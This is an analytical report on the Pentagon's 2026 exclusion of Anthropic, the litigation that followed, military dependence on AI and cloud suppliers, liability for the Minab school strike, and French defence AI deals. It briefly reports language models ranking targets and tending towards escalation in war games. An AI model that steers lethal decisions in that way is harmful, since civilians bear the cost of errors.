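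It is harder to apply the rules to less visible uses, such as when an engineer asks Claude to find a fault in code that the company will later deliver to the Air Force. The 2018 law lets the Pentagon bar subcontracts that use an excluded supplier to perform work for it, and whether a general chatbot subscription counts depends on the wording of the Pentagon's orders and contracts. The older law's regulations exempt equipment that a contractor acquires only incidentally to a contract, but that exemption applies to the designation that Lin struck down. Lawyers at Blank Rome recommended that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A cautious company may stop even where the law does not require it, because separating military from civilian work inside one office is expensive and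 the company could lose a contract if it makes a mistake.

### The case for each side

The government's case starts from democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law on surveillance or weapons, but neither can remove the head of a private company. If several suppliers each set their own limits on models in the same command system, an officer may not know which lawful orders the system will carry out. Thayer (2026), who also filed a brief supporting the government, criticised Lin in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* for giving too little weight to this "operational uncertainty".

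Subcontractors also pose a problem for the Pentagon, which can stop buying Claude directly but may still buy products that contain it. Lin suggested that ordinary procurement rules could deal with this. The rule she cited applies to companies that the government has suspended, debarred or proposed to debar, and it exempts commercial off-the-shelf products. It might not cover a widely sold model whose developer has only insisted on its licence terms.

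Anthropic's case is that civilian control of the armed forces does not let the government decide what every company must sell. The Pentagon knew about the limits when it bought Claude, and nobody disputed its right to choose another supplier. A developer also knows things about its model's failures that a customer may not, so its limits can give customers useful safety information. If refusing to sell on the Pentagon's terms counts as a security risk, later suppliers will negotiate under the threat of losing their other customers too. Democratic accountability also supports Anthropic in one respect, because Congress, which is elected too, put conditions on the secretary's power to exclude suppliers.

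If OpenAI's safety programs work as the company describes, they give it more power to block a request than Anthropic has, which could also count as "denying" the use of a product under the majority's definitions. The Pentagon accepted this arrangement in its agreement with OpenAI, so it has not treated the company as a risk. Under the majority's reading, a supplier's legal position then depends less on how much control it keeps than on whether the Pentagon has agreed to that control.

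The government's argument justifies removing a model with unwanted restrictions from military systems, including those that contractors supply. The government could have achieved much of that without calling the developer a security risk, by adding a clause to each prime contract that required models to come with "any lawful use" terms. The argument does not justify the boycott of 27 February, which the government stopped defending.

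### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to have either the same three judges or the full court reconsider the ruling. Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reported that Anthropic also warned that other American companies could be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

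The court had not decided the request for a rehearing by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are too few to support a confident prediction, and courts of appeals rarely grant such requests. Granting a rehearing would ordinarily set aside the panel's judgment, but the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic would remain in force unless the judges suspended it.

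The government had separately asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to overturn Lin's March injunction. Both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The Ninth Circuit does not have to follow the D.C. Circuit's view of the First Amendment, so the two courts could disagree, and the dispute could eventually reach the Supreme Court.

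## Do the alliances make armed forces dependent on a few suppliers?

In September 2026 an appeals court let the Pentagon keep Anthropic out of its systems, as Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. By then the Pentagon had spent six months replacing Anthropic's Claude, so the episode is the best available test of how much the Pentagon depended on one AI supplier.

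An army depends on a supplier, rather than just using its product heavily, if replacing that supplier would take a lot of time or money, or leave staff without something they need in the meantime. The difficulty varies with what is being replaced. To replace a model, engineers have to get another one approved for the network and rewrite the instructions and automated tasks they wrote for the old one. To leave a cloud provider, they must also rebuild any software that relies on the provider's own services. Replacing a data platform means moving the records, permissions and working habits of everyone who uses it. New hardware needs a new design, tests and a factory.

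### How hard was it to remove Claude?

In February a senior Pentagon official predicted that Claude would be "an enormous pain in the ass to disentangle" (Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026)). Emil Michael, the undersecretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said it was a shock to discover how much the department relied on the company, according to Fortune (2026). After the ban, Microsoft asked for a pause to avoid hampering soldiers (Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026)). In mid-March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that even starting the transition away from Anthropic would take more than a month (Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)).

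Air Force Times (2026) gives the most detailed account of the early difficulties, in interviews with Pentagon staff and contractors published that March. Some staff had gone back to searching large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel. Developers were losing Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and the agents they had created to sift through data. People had also used Claude Code to create prompts and workflows for the Maven Smart System, so Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. Joe Saunders, head of the contractor RunSafe Security, said security certification for a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Some users delayed the change on purpose, and one federal agency's chief information officer was betting that the two sides would settle before the deadline.

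By September officials described a much easier process. Michael said on 10 September that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models, Vincent reported. He said all the Palantir work had moved "months ago" and that he expected to finish by the end of the month. The Pentagon's order of 5 March had set a 180-day deadline, which passed around 1 September, so the work was only slightly late. In October Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with no operational impact, according to Stan.

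Later that month, Toh and Mullins wrote that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had stopped relying on Anthropic's technology or found an adequate replacement. But the reports they cite for its struggle to remove Claude date from March, so Michael's figure is better evidence on the removal. His figure doesn't show whether the replacements are as good as Claude, and the Pentagon has not published a comparison.

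Everyone in this argument has a stake in it. Michael was defending the ban while a court considered it, and Sankar's company sells the ability to switch models. The staff who complained in March had spent months building things with Claude. Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its own technical capacity, and their case is stronger if the Pentagon can't easily change suppliers.

Michael's 90 per cent is also hard to interpret because he did not say whether he was counting systems, users or requests. An office that had moved nine small tools off Claude but left its largest one on it could report the same figure. Sankar's claim is more plausible for combat operations than for office work, given the return to Excel. The Pentagon also kept using Claude in the war with Iran after the ban, which gave it time to prepare a substitute. It could keep using Claude because Anthropic had no way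 to switch off the installed copies.

Even so, Palantir apparently replaced the model in Maven in less than six months, well below Saunders's estimate. The platform's design probably helped, since it lets customers switch models. The Pentagon may also have hurried the security checks, but it has not described them.

### A Navy system that could not leave Microsoft

In 2025 the Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), which buys and maintains the Navy's ships, needed a new contract for a system that ran on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. It dealt only with Microsoft because, according to its *Justification & Approval for Federal Acquisition Regulation Subpart 16.5 Acquisitions*, moving to another provider would mean re-engineering the system "from the ground up", with a delay of at least 36 months. NAVSEA would also have to pay for the old system while engineers built the new one. Fifteen Navy organisations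 depended on the system for work that included weapons testing and wargaming.

The system was hard to move to another cloud because it relied on Microsoft's own services for databases, encryption keys, monitoring and data transfer between the Impact Level 5 and Level 6 networks. Rival clouds had similar services, but NAVSEA had verified only Microsoft's for its types and volume of data. Another provider would also need new security approvals. Amazon, Google and Oracle all told NAVSEA that they could not support the full system in its existing configuration or in the time available.

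NAVSEA wrote this document to justify skipping a competition, so it had a reason to stress the difficulty. Asking competitors to match the "current configuration" also made it likely that only Microsoft would qualify. But even half the estimated delay would be three times the longest plausible time for replacing Claude in Maven.

Washington Technology reported in *Navy awards Microsoft sole-source cloud contract, admits vendor lock-in risk* (2025) that the command admitted it risked lock-in. The command plans to use more open containers, which package an application with its supporting software so that it can run on different clouds. This should help with new applications, but engineers would still have to rework the old ones.

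Having several suppliers does not solve this problem. The Navy has orders with all four of the Pentagon's main cloud providers, and NAVSEA uses two. That gives the command a choice for its next system but does little to help it move an existing one. In February 2026 the Government Accountability Office upheld orders that NAVSEA had given without competition to Amazon ($76 million) and Microsoft ($65 million) (Bloomberg Government's *Amazon, Microsoft Cloud Services Orders Withstand G2’s Protests* (2026)). G2 Ops, the small company that held the earlier contract, then sued over the Microsoft order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft’s Cloud Award Violates Research Program, Suit Says* (2026).

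### Does power move to the platform owner?

If the Pentagon can replace a model in months, a developer that raises its price or adds a condition may lose its place to a competitor. The company that owns the platform is in a stronger position because users and their data stay on it whichever model is running. Sankar said the ability to choose and switch models has driven Palantir's commercial growth.

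The armed forces license Maven from Palantir, which owns it. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract by $795 million, to more than $1 billion, according to DefenseScoop's *‘Growing demand’ sparks DOD to raise Palantir’s Maven contract* (2025). That September the U.S. Marine Corps announced its own service-wide licence in *Marine Corps partners with Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2025).

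The Pentagon deepened its commitment to Maven during its dispute with Anthropic. On 9 March 2026, six days after the formal designation, Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, announced that Maven would become a "program of record", a formally approved programme in the Pentagon's budget. CSIS reports that the budget request for fiscal 2027 included $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system, the Joint Fires Network. The Pentagon was therefore making a longer commitment to Maven's supplier, whose product would be harder to replace, while removing Anthropic.

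One common answer to lock-in is a "modular open systems approach", which uses open technical interfaces to let different companies' products work together. An article in War on the Rocks argues that this is necessary but not enough, because it governs the connections between programs and not the meaning of the data. The vendor can still control the ontology, which defines what each label means. Suppose one unit marks a vehicle "hostile" after a sensor match, while another does so only after an analyst has checked. A new platform could import both records through an open connection, but its users would need the old definitions to know that "hostile" meant something different in each.

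Palantir's power has limits. The Pentagon decided that Claude had to be removed, and Palantir had to do the rebuilding. Developers with their own classified agreements also negotiate permitted uses directly with the department. Palantir mainly gains protection from being replaced, which should help it negotiate prices, but it gains no right to decide which military operations are acceptable.

Other defence companies may also benefit if model developers have less power. Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, supported the blacklisting of Anthropic and said he would have reacted more forcefully. He may believe this on principle, but Anduril has less to fear from a model supplier that cannot impose conditions.

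Cloud providers and chip makers might gain more than Palantir. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that any lead in model performance will probably be short-lived, and that the lasting competition will be over infrastructure such as energy, chips and computing capacity. It expects defence demand for AI computing to far exceed even optimistic forecasts of government supply. If it is right, a military could have several good models to choose from and still struggle to find enough approved servers to run them.

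### What has the Army actually ordered?

Large framework contracts could make the platforms harder to replace. Palantir and Anduril both pressed for changes in how the Pentagon buys technology. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), Sankar called for a "defense Reformation" and Anduril published a 7,000-word statement.

Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Deal Shifts Army IT Buying Strategy* (2025) noted that the Army signed its agreement with Palantir, worth up to $10 billion, four months after cancelling a software competition of the same size. Palantir was the only bidder. According to the contract database HigherGov, the government's reason was that it believed only one company could provide the product.

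Federal Compass, a commercial contract tracker, lists $414.1 million in orders in its *Consolidated Enterprise Agreement for Palantir USG Inc's Commercial Solutions*, or about four per cent of the $10 billion ceiling. The listed orders cover only the first five months of the ten-year agreement, and at that pace the Army and other buyers would reach almost the full ceiling. However, a single order in November 2025 accounted for $252.5 million, and without it the total would be on pace for just under $4 billion. The agreement also absorbed existing contracts, so some of this spending would have gone to Palantir anyway.

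According to Breaking Defense's *Army awards Anduril counter-drone task order* (2026), Anduril's first order was worth $87 million, less than half of one per cent of the contract's $20 billion ceiling. The order matters more for dependence than its price suggests, because a task force responsible for counter-drone defence across the Pentagon chose Anduril's Lattice as its command software. Companies that sell radars or jammers to the task force will therefore have a strong reason to make them work with Lattice.

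Neither agreement bans competition. Officials said that programmes could still hold a competition outside Palantir's contract, though the U.S. Army had promised the company an undisclosed minimum amount of business (Defense-Aerospace's *U.S. Army Consolidates Software Buying Under $10B Deal With Palantir*). In its notice of Anduril's contract, the Army said that the deal would not replace competition on future programmes. But a busy official can order from an agreed price list instead of spending months running a competition, which gives the established supplier an advantage even if the rules are neutral.

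Hardware can tie Palantir's and Anduril's products together. Anduril makes the hardware for the Army's TITAN trucks, and Akash Jain, who heads Palantir's government business, described the approach as "bending the metal around the software" in Axios' *Army taps Palantir for 8 AI-fueled TITAN trucks* (2026). This makes the software easier to improve, but a competitor's software might not fit the truck as well. More than two years passed between Palantir's prototype award and the latest production order, and a new supplier would probably need about as long.

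### GenAI.mil as a way around the intermediaries

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own portal, lets staff choose between Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok without going through Palantir. If one supplier leaves, staff can keep using the others.

It cannot yet replace Palantir's software, partly because it is for unclassified work. One official told Vincent that it also has no API, which would let other programs send requests to a model. Without one, someone has to copy a week's faults from a maintenance database by hand for Gemini to summarise them.

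The same official said that 20 minutes of work at home with a personal Claude subscription could produce as much as four hours on government systems. The gap reflects the restrictions on government computers as well as the quality of the portal. This official could not build agents, but the GenAI.mil task force was training sailors to build them in July, so some users may have tools that others lack. Another official was more positive and refused to look at any work that staff had not run through AI at least once.

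### Small AI companies and SpaceX

Anthropic's removal also created openings for smaller companies. Stone (2026) reported in *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* that generals and investors were suddenly calling startups such as EdgeRunner AI and Smack Technologies, which had 19 employees. Second Front, which helps technology firms qualify for secure Pentagon networks, said demand had risen massively.

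These accounts come from the companies themselves and mostly describe meetings and requests for demonstrations. A company with 19 employees could adapt a model to military planning, but it is unlikely to train one that competes with ChatGPT across all its uses, so it would probably need a larger company's model or computing power. Small firms may therefore give the Pentagon more choice of applications without much reducing its reliance on the biggest suppliers.

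SpaceX, by contrast, has combined several layers. It absorbed xAI, the developer of Grok, in February 2026, and now trains a leading model as well as launching military satellites and selling satellite communications to the armed forces.

When the Pentagon banned Anthropic, it lost access to Claude. A similar dispute with SpaceX would be riskier because the company provides rocket launches as well as Grok. The Pentagon could try to limit a ban to Grok, but it would still have to negotiate with the same company about launches. SpaceX would also have more to lose than Anthropic did, because a dispute over Grok could endanger much larger contracts. There is no public evidence that either side has linked Grok to launches.

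Google and Microsoft also supply more than one layer. The Pentagon may therefore be less independent of individual suppliers than a list of eight companies approved for classified AI suggests. If two models run on the same company's servers, a dispute with that company could affect both.

### Remedies and their costs

Michael's remedy is to use several models. He said that relying on one would have been a mistake even without the dispute, because its developer might have fallen behind. But each additional model needs its own approval and tests, and a backup that nobody uses may not work when staff need it. More importantly, models are already the easiest layer to replace, and giving analysts a choice of three models in Maven doesn't make them less dependent on Maven itself.

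Open-weight models, such as NVIDIA's Nemotron, offer better protection against a supplier's withdrawal, but the military would still rely on someone to train the next version. If NVIDIA stopped releasing new models, the Pentagon's copy would keep working but gradually fall behind, which is the problem Michael wanted to avoid.

Some critics want public ownership. An opinion article from Fox News cites the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, and argues that the government should own its core military algorithms. The comparison is weak because language models, unlike the bomb, have commercial customers who help to pay for them. A position paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, quoted in critical notes by Lockwood, proposes publicly owned layers that could include cloud infrastructure, data and model development. Toh and Mullins propose a more selective approach, in which the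 government would continue to buy commercial technology but rebuild its ability to develop and oversee the data systems. They accept that this would bring some inefficiency and higher initial costs.

The main objection to the Pentagon building such systems itself is that it may be bad at it. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office found that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide its wider effort to connect sensors and commanders, which Maven now supports. CSIS notes that the auditors also found duplicated work and restrictive data rules. If the Pentagon starts building before it has settled what it needs, it could spend years producing systems worse than those it already rents.

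The War on the Rocks article proposes a cheaper approach, in which the government tolerates some dependence on commercial platforms but keeps the authority to set and change their definitions of terms such as "hostile" and "confirmed". This would help users understand and check the system, but would not by itself make the platform replaceable. To find out whether the definitions worked on another platform, the Pentagon would have to move some real work to it and pay for both during the trial.

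All of these remedies require officials who understand the technology. Michael's surprise at the reliance on Anthropic suggests that senior leaders did not clearly understand what their own systems used. More in-house engineers could track such dependencies and test replacements before a crisis, but they are hard to keep because AI companies can pay far more than the government. The technology executives in the Army Reserve are a quicker source of expertise, but most came from actual or potential suppliers.

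## Who answers for harm when several companies' systems are involved?

At about 10:45 a.m. on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The strike killed at least 175 people, many of them young children, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Other counts range from 157 (a United Nations mission) to 182 (Iranian state media). According to Brian Hudson's *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Palantir's Maven Smart System supported almost all American strikes in Iran. Because several companies contribute to Maven, a mistaken strike can have causes in more than one organisation.

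### What happened at Minab

The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. In late June President Trump said "I don't think it was us", The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. But Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, officials had already told The New York Times that investigators held the United States responsible.

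The error seems to have started in the military's records, which still listed the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains that the Guard's compound in Minab would have been a "deliberate target", one that staff choose in advance, probably from a list the United States has built up over decades. Military lawyers examine that list, and reviewers check the targets again in the last day or two before a strike. Gizmodo, summarising The New York Times, reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the school as a target and passed the label to Central Command.

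People had at least two chances to catch the mistake. An intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier and written a note, but the military's systems did not share information and the note went unseen, according to a Los Angeles Times report relayed by The Decoder. The Pentagon's software for developing targets also gave repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. Three sources told CNN that officials bypassed the warnings for "expediency", and that this directly contributed to the strike (The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026)).

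In September Bloomberg published an investigation that added reliance on AI to the causes of the strike, citing officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. According to Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, the officials blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. That headline overstates the finding, since AI was one of four causes and the Pentagon has not published any conclusion. Stan's summary of Bloomberg's report also limits the reliance to some of Central Command's staff.

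Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). "Recommended" could mean the software found the compound on its own in a satellite image, or it could mean the software ranked a target already on the list highly. The second reading better fits the old database entry. In that case, Maven repeated a human error and made it more likely that somebody would act on it.

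The Pentagon says that Maven does not select or remove targets independently and that human commanders decide on strikes. Palantir's Shyam Sankar similarly describes targeting as a process, not a choice made by AI. Even so, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the software since the strike. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use.

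It is not known whether a language model played any part. In March, Air Force Times wrote that Claude ranked targets inside Maven and drafted legal justifications for strikes. Defense One (2026) argued that much of the speculation was wrong about Claude's role, because Claude was one part of a larger system. Officials told The New York Times that month that AI was an "unlikely" cause, but they spoke six months before Bloomberg's report, when the inquiry was at an early stage. None of these accounts shows that Claude or any other language model proposed the school as a target, ranked it or wrote about it.

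The inquiry's findings reached Central Command in April. An official quoted by Egypt Independent attributed the delay since then to failures that went back years and involved several layers of the military. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not released them in late October, so outsiders don't know what Maven displayed about the site, who dismissed the warnings, or how much time the reviewers had.

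### The duties that exist now

Each participant in a strike like this one has some legal duty, but most of the companies' duties are to their customers.

| Participant | Main duty | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | Take feasible steps to verify that the target is military; weigh the expected harm to civilians; cancel the attack if the target turns out to be civilian | Mainly the US military justice system |
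| Operator or analyst | Follow targeting procedures and refuse clearly unlawful orders | Superiors and the military justice system |
| Prime contractor or neoprime | Deliver what the contract specifies | The Pentagon |
| Cloud provider | Keep the service secure and available, and keep the logs the contract requires | The Pentagon, or the prime that rents the service |
| Model developer | Meet the terms of its contract or licence, which rarely promise that every answer is correct | The Pentagon, or the prime that bought the model |

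The law of armed conflict puts the heaviest duties on commanders. The United States has not ratified the 1977 treaty that sets out in most detail the precautions they must take to protect civilians, but its military manual also requires feasible precautions. A mistaken attack is not automatically a war crime, because nobody is criminally liable for a wartime act unless somebody acted wilfully (Crootof, 2026, *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*). The UN mission nonetheless found grounds to believe that the Minab strike was a war crime. Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness can count as wilful, so the reported decision to bypass the warnings could matter a great deal.

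Punishment has been rare in similar cases. An American strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killed at least 42 people in 2015. The military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges. It punished nobody for the 2021 drone strike in Kabul. Orenstein (2026) argues in *When Intelligence Fails* that the law of armed conflict also requires the military to learn from Minab and reform.

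Two safeguards that apply before a weapon enters service would probably not have caught this error. The first is a weapons review, in which military lawyers check whether a new weapon is lawful. They can approve a cruise missile without seeing the database that will supply its targets. The second is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 version, which OpenAI's contract cites, requires human judgment over the use of force, realistic testing and, for some autonomous weapons, a review by senior officials. But it defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A system that recommends a target to a person, who then orders a missile launch, falls outside that definition even if the person almost always agrees.

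### Can victims sue the companies?

American law gives military contractors a strong defence. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) the Supreme Court considered the death of a Marine pilot who drowned when he could not open his helicopter's escape hatch. It held that a manufacturer is not liable for a design defect in military equipment if three conditions are met:

1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
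2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The manufacturer warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

Suppose the family of a child killed in Minab sued Palantir, arguing that Maven should have shown the age of the intelligence more clearly. Palantir would have to show that officials had approved that part of the design in some detail. This is plausible, because the company developed the software alongside its military users. If the software had given a warning that staff ignored, Palantir would also have a good argument that it met the third condition.

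The defence fits a general language model less well because the government does not specify how the developer trains it. The condition about warnings still gives developers a reason to disclose what their models do badly. Anthropic disclosed its models' weaknesses for use in autonomous weapons, but it also insisted on a contractual limit and lost its place in Pentagon systems. Other developers may conclude that it is safer to disclose the weaknesses without insisting on a limit.

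Families of people killed in combat also face legal protections for the government and its contractors. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian passenger plane, killing 290 civilians. Crootof writes that the ship's Aegis combat system had marked the airliner with a fighter jet icon. Relatives sued the government and companies that had built Aegis, but a federal appeals court dismissed the case in 1992. Congress had exempted the government from ordinary negligence claims over combat, and the court reasoned that suits against the manufacturers would defeat the purpose of that exemption. Courts have since disagreed about how far contractors are protected when they break their instructions.

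Warranties do little for victims either. The government's standard terms for commercial products require the seller to warrant that a product is fit for the purpose stated in the contract, but they normally exclude liability for the wider consequences of a defect. The warranty is also made to the government, so if Maven had a fault, the Pentagon could demand a repair, but a family in Minab would have no claim under the contract. Other transaction agreements may not contain even this warranty.

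Crootof concludes that the Pentagon should answer for how it chooses targets, and that companies are the wrong safeguard to rely on. The Pentagon controls the database, the staffing and the decision to strike. But Palantir helped to redesign how Maven checks intelligence after the strike, so a supplier can also affect the risk. A company that can reduce a danger but rarely bears the consequences has less reason to act early.

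### Why joint systems are hard to investigate

Before anyone can assign blame, investigators have to reconstruct what happened, and each organisation may hold only part of the record. Suppose an analyst asks an AI assistant for a summary of a site, and the answer leaves out a school. The data platform's log might show which records the assistant retrieved, and the application's log might contain the standing instructions and the answer. The cloud provider might know only that a server was busy for six seconds. Investigators may struggle to match these logs if their clocks or labels differ.

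The US military has said that it cannot tell whether specific strikes used AI, according to Airwars. Yet Central Command's chief technology officer said that image recognition had helped to identify the more than 85 targets that American forces attacked in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. Iraq's government said that the strikes hit civilian sites.

Secrecy creates further gaps. A developer treats its training data and methods as trade secrets, while the Pentagon classifies its staff's questions to the model. An engineer who could explain a strange answer may therefore lack the clearance to read it. Investigators with clearance may have no right to examine how the developer trained the model. The companies also have little incentive to volunteer evidence that a component failed, especially if they want another contract.

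The system may also have changed by the time investigators arrive. Maven now has different language models than it had in February, and dozens of new checks. Investigators who repeated the Minab planning process on today's software could not tell whether the February version would have given the same answer. They could test that version only if the Pentagon had kept the old model, its standing instructions and a copy of the database from that day. Even then, they would have to run the test many times, because language models can give different answers to the same question.

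Testing before use has a similar weakness, because each company mostly tests its own part. If an image recogniser, a program that matches records and a language model each get 95 per cent of cases right, and their errors are independent, all three will be right in only about 86 per cent of cases. But the errors may not be independent, because a language model can repeat the recogniser's mistake. Its summary can pass the developer's test because it is faithful to its source, yet still give the commander a false picture. Only a test of the full process, including the people involved and some deliberately outdated records, would be likely to expose this.

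### Does a human always decide?

David Petraeus, a retired general and former head of Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision at Minab. He is probably right, and the Pentagon's account is consistent with this. But a person can approve a strike without examining it properly, so the time available for each review and the reviewer's attitude to the software also matter.

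The United States struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Sankar's figure of four hours to plan 1,000 strikes probably excludes earlier checks on deliberate targets. Thirty reviewers working 12 hours a day for two days could spend about 43 minutes on each of 1,000 targets, but ten reviewers could spend only 14. Staff cuts therefore affect how much control humans have in practice. Crootof reports that, after a 2022 plan, the Pentagon hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm, then eliminated their positions under Pete Hegseth.

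People also tend to defer to machines, which psychologists call automation bias. On the *Vincennes*, the crew had data that contradicted the fighter icon but fired anyway. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested this tendency in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, published as *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). Participants had to identify aircraft, and some received advice from an AI system. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew the most.

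The participants were members of the public, and the advice did not come from a language model. Officers have more training and more at stake, which could make them more careful. But a language model produces fluent explanations, which may be more persuasive than a label on a picture. Crootof adds that language models have tended towards escalation in war games, and that officers may feel less troubled by a hard moral decision once they have handed it to a machine. The experiment therefore cannot replace a test of planning staff using language models, but it is a reason to run one.

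Defenders of the software can reply that people make deadly mistakes without it. Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of all civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan. A program can compare thousands of old database entries with recent images and public maps, which no team of analysts could do in the days before a war. At Minab, if CNN's sources are right, the software's warnings were correct and people overrode them. Better use of automation might have prevented the strike, although a Ukrainian drone developer quoted in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) saw it as an example of a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

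That reply is strong for software that looks for reasons not to strike, but weaker for software that finds targets faster than people can check them. Maven does both. Its accuracy is also uncertain. According to 2024 figures that Air Force Times repeated, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. The software has probably improved since then, but the Pentagon has not published a newer comparison. Maven still cannot correct the military's main intelligence databases, so a person has to act on each inconsistency it flags. If it flags 300 targets out of 1,000, hurried staff may start to dismiss the flags.

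One remedy would be to block a strike until a named officer had resolved the warning in writing. This would slow down some legitimate attacks but leave a record of who decided and what they knew. Hudson wants a rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after any strike that causes grave civilian harm. Crootof proposes compensating civilians for wartime accidents, since neither American nor international law now guarantees them anything. Such a scheme could pay a family without first establishing whether the database, the software or the commander was at fault. It would give the companies a reason to improve their components only if their contracts made them share the cost.

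## How do such alliances work outside the United States?

A foreign government that uses the same American software as the Pentagon has less influence over the suppliers, because the Pentagon can write its own contract clauses and punish a supplier that rejects them. The foreign government must also consider what the US government might tell those companies to do. France is trying to buy from a domestic developer, while NATO and Britain rent American platforms. Israel combines American cloud services with its own software and weapons, and China draws on its own civilian industry.

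### Mistral and the French armed forces

Mistral AI, founded in Paris in 2023, is Europe's leading developer of large language models. In March 2025 it signed a first protocol with AMIAD, the French defence ministry's AI agency, which the ministry presented as a step towards a strategic relationship. A three-year framework agreement followed on 16 December 2025, according to Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision-making*. The agreement covers the armed forces and several public bodies under the ministry, including the Atomic Energy Commission and the Navy's hydrographic service. Marchandon quotes Mistral as saying that its software would run on "France's own infrastructure" and that it would fine-tune models for the ministry.

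Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, does not want the power to set permitted uses. "Choices about deployment and usage are not our business," he said in AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used* (2026). He argued that a defence ministry has much more legitimacy to decide than a supplier, and that Mistral's responsibility is to choose its customers. Mensch, as a supplier, is making an argument close to the Pentagon's against Anthropic.

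Mistral also has more to lose than Anthropic did from a dispute with a military customer. Contracts with the French, Singaporean and Luxembourg armed forces provide 10 to 15 per cent of its revenue, whereas Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was a very small part of its sales.

Mistral's alliance with Helsing, a German defence company that makes strike drones, is more technically ambitious. Helsing (2025) announced on 10 February 2025 that the two would develop vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and written or spoken instructions and produce actions for a machine. An operator could tell a drone to inspect the damaged end of a bridge, and the model would have to recognise the damage and work out where to fly. In the voice-control design from the American drone contest, ordinary software planned the route. It would be harder to claim that the language model only translates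 when it also does the planning.

In April 2026, Mistral AI's *Helsing develops next-generation AI systems for European defense* (2026) still described the two companies' partnership as active, but it used nearly the same words as the original announcement and named no finished product. Helsing unveiled Clarity, a military intelligence program, in November 2026. Neither company has shown that soldiers use a jointly built model.

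Mistral has since partnered with a larger manufacturer, signing a five-year agreement with Airbus in May 2026. Mistral AI's *AI Now Summit 2026* (2026) describes the partnership as running from initial design to "on-board capabilities" and covering Airbus's defence business. AFP noted that Mistral's smaller models could go into drones or other weapons, though no such product had been announced.

France accepts some reliance on foreign suppliers for defence AI. On 19 June 2026 the armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, declared defence AI an essential security interest, a status that lets the ministry use exceptional purchasing procedures under European law. According to the French Ministry of the Armed Forces' *Intelligence artificielle : L’IA de défense désignée comme intérêt essentiel de sécurité* (2026), the state must control "the dependencies to which it consents". The ministry had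 already chosen the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise, with the French telecoms operator Orange, to build its classified supercomputer, Asgard, so a French model on a French military network can still need American hardware.

The new status should also cut the time some purchases take from months to weeks. That may help startups, as Vautrin said, but it could also help Mistral keep its position if officials use the faster procedures to avoid competitive bidding.

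### NATO's copy of Maven

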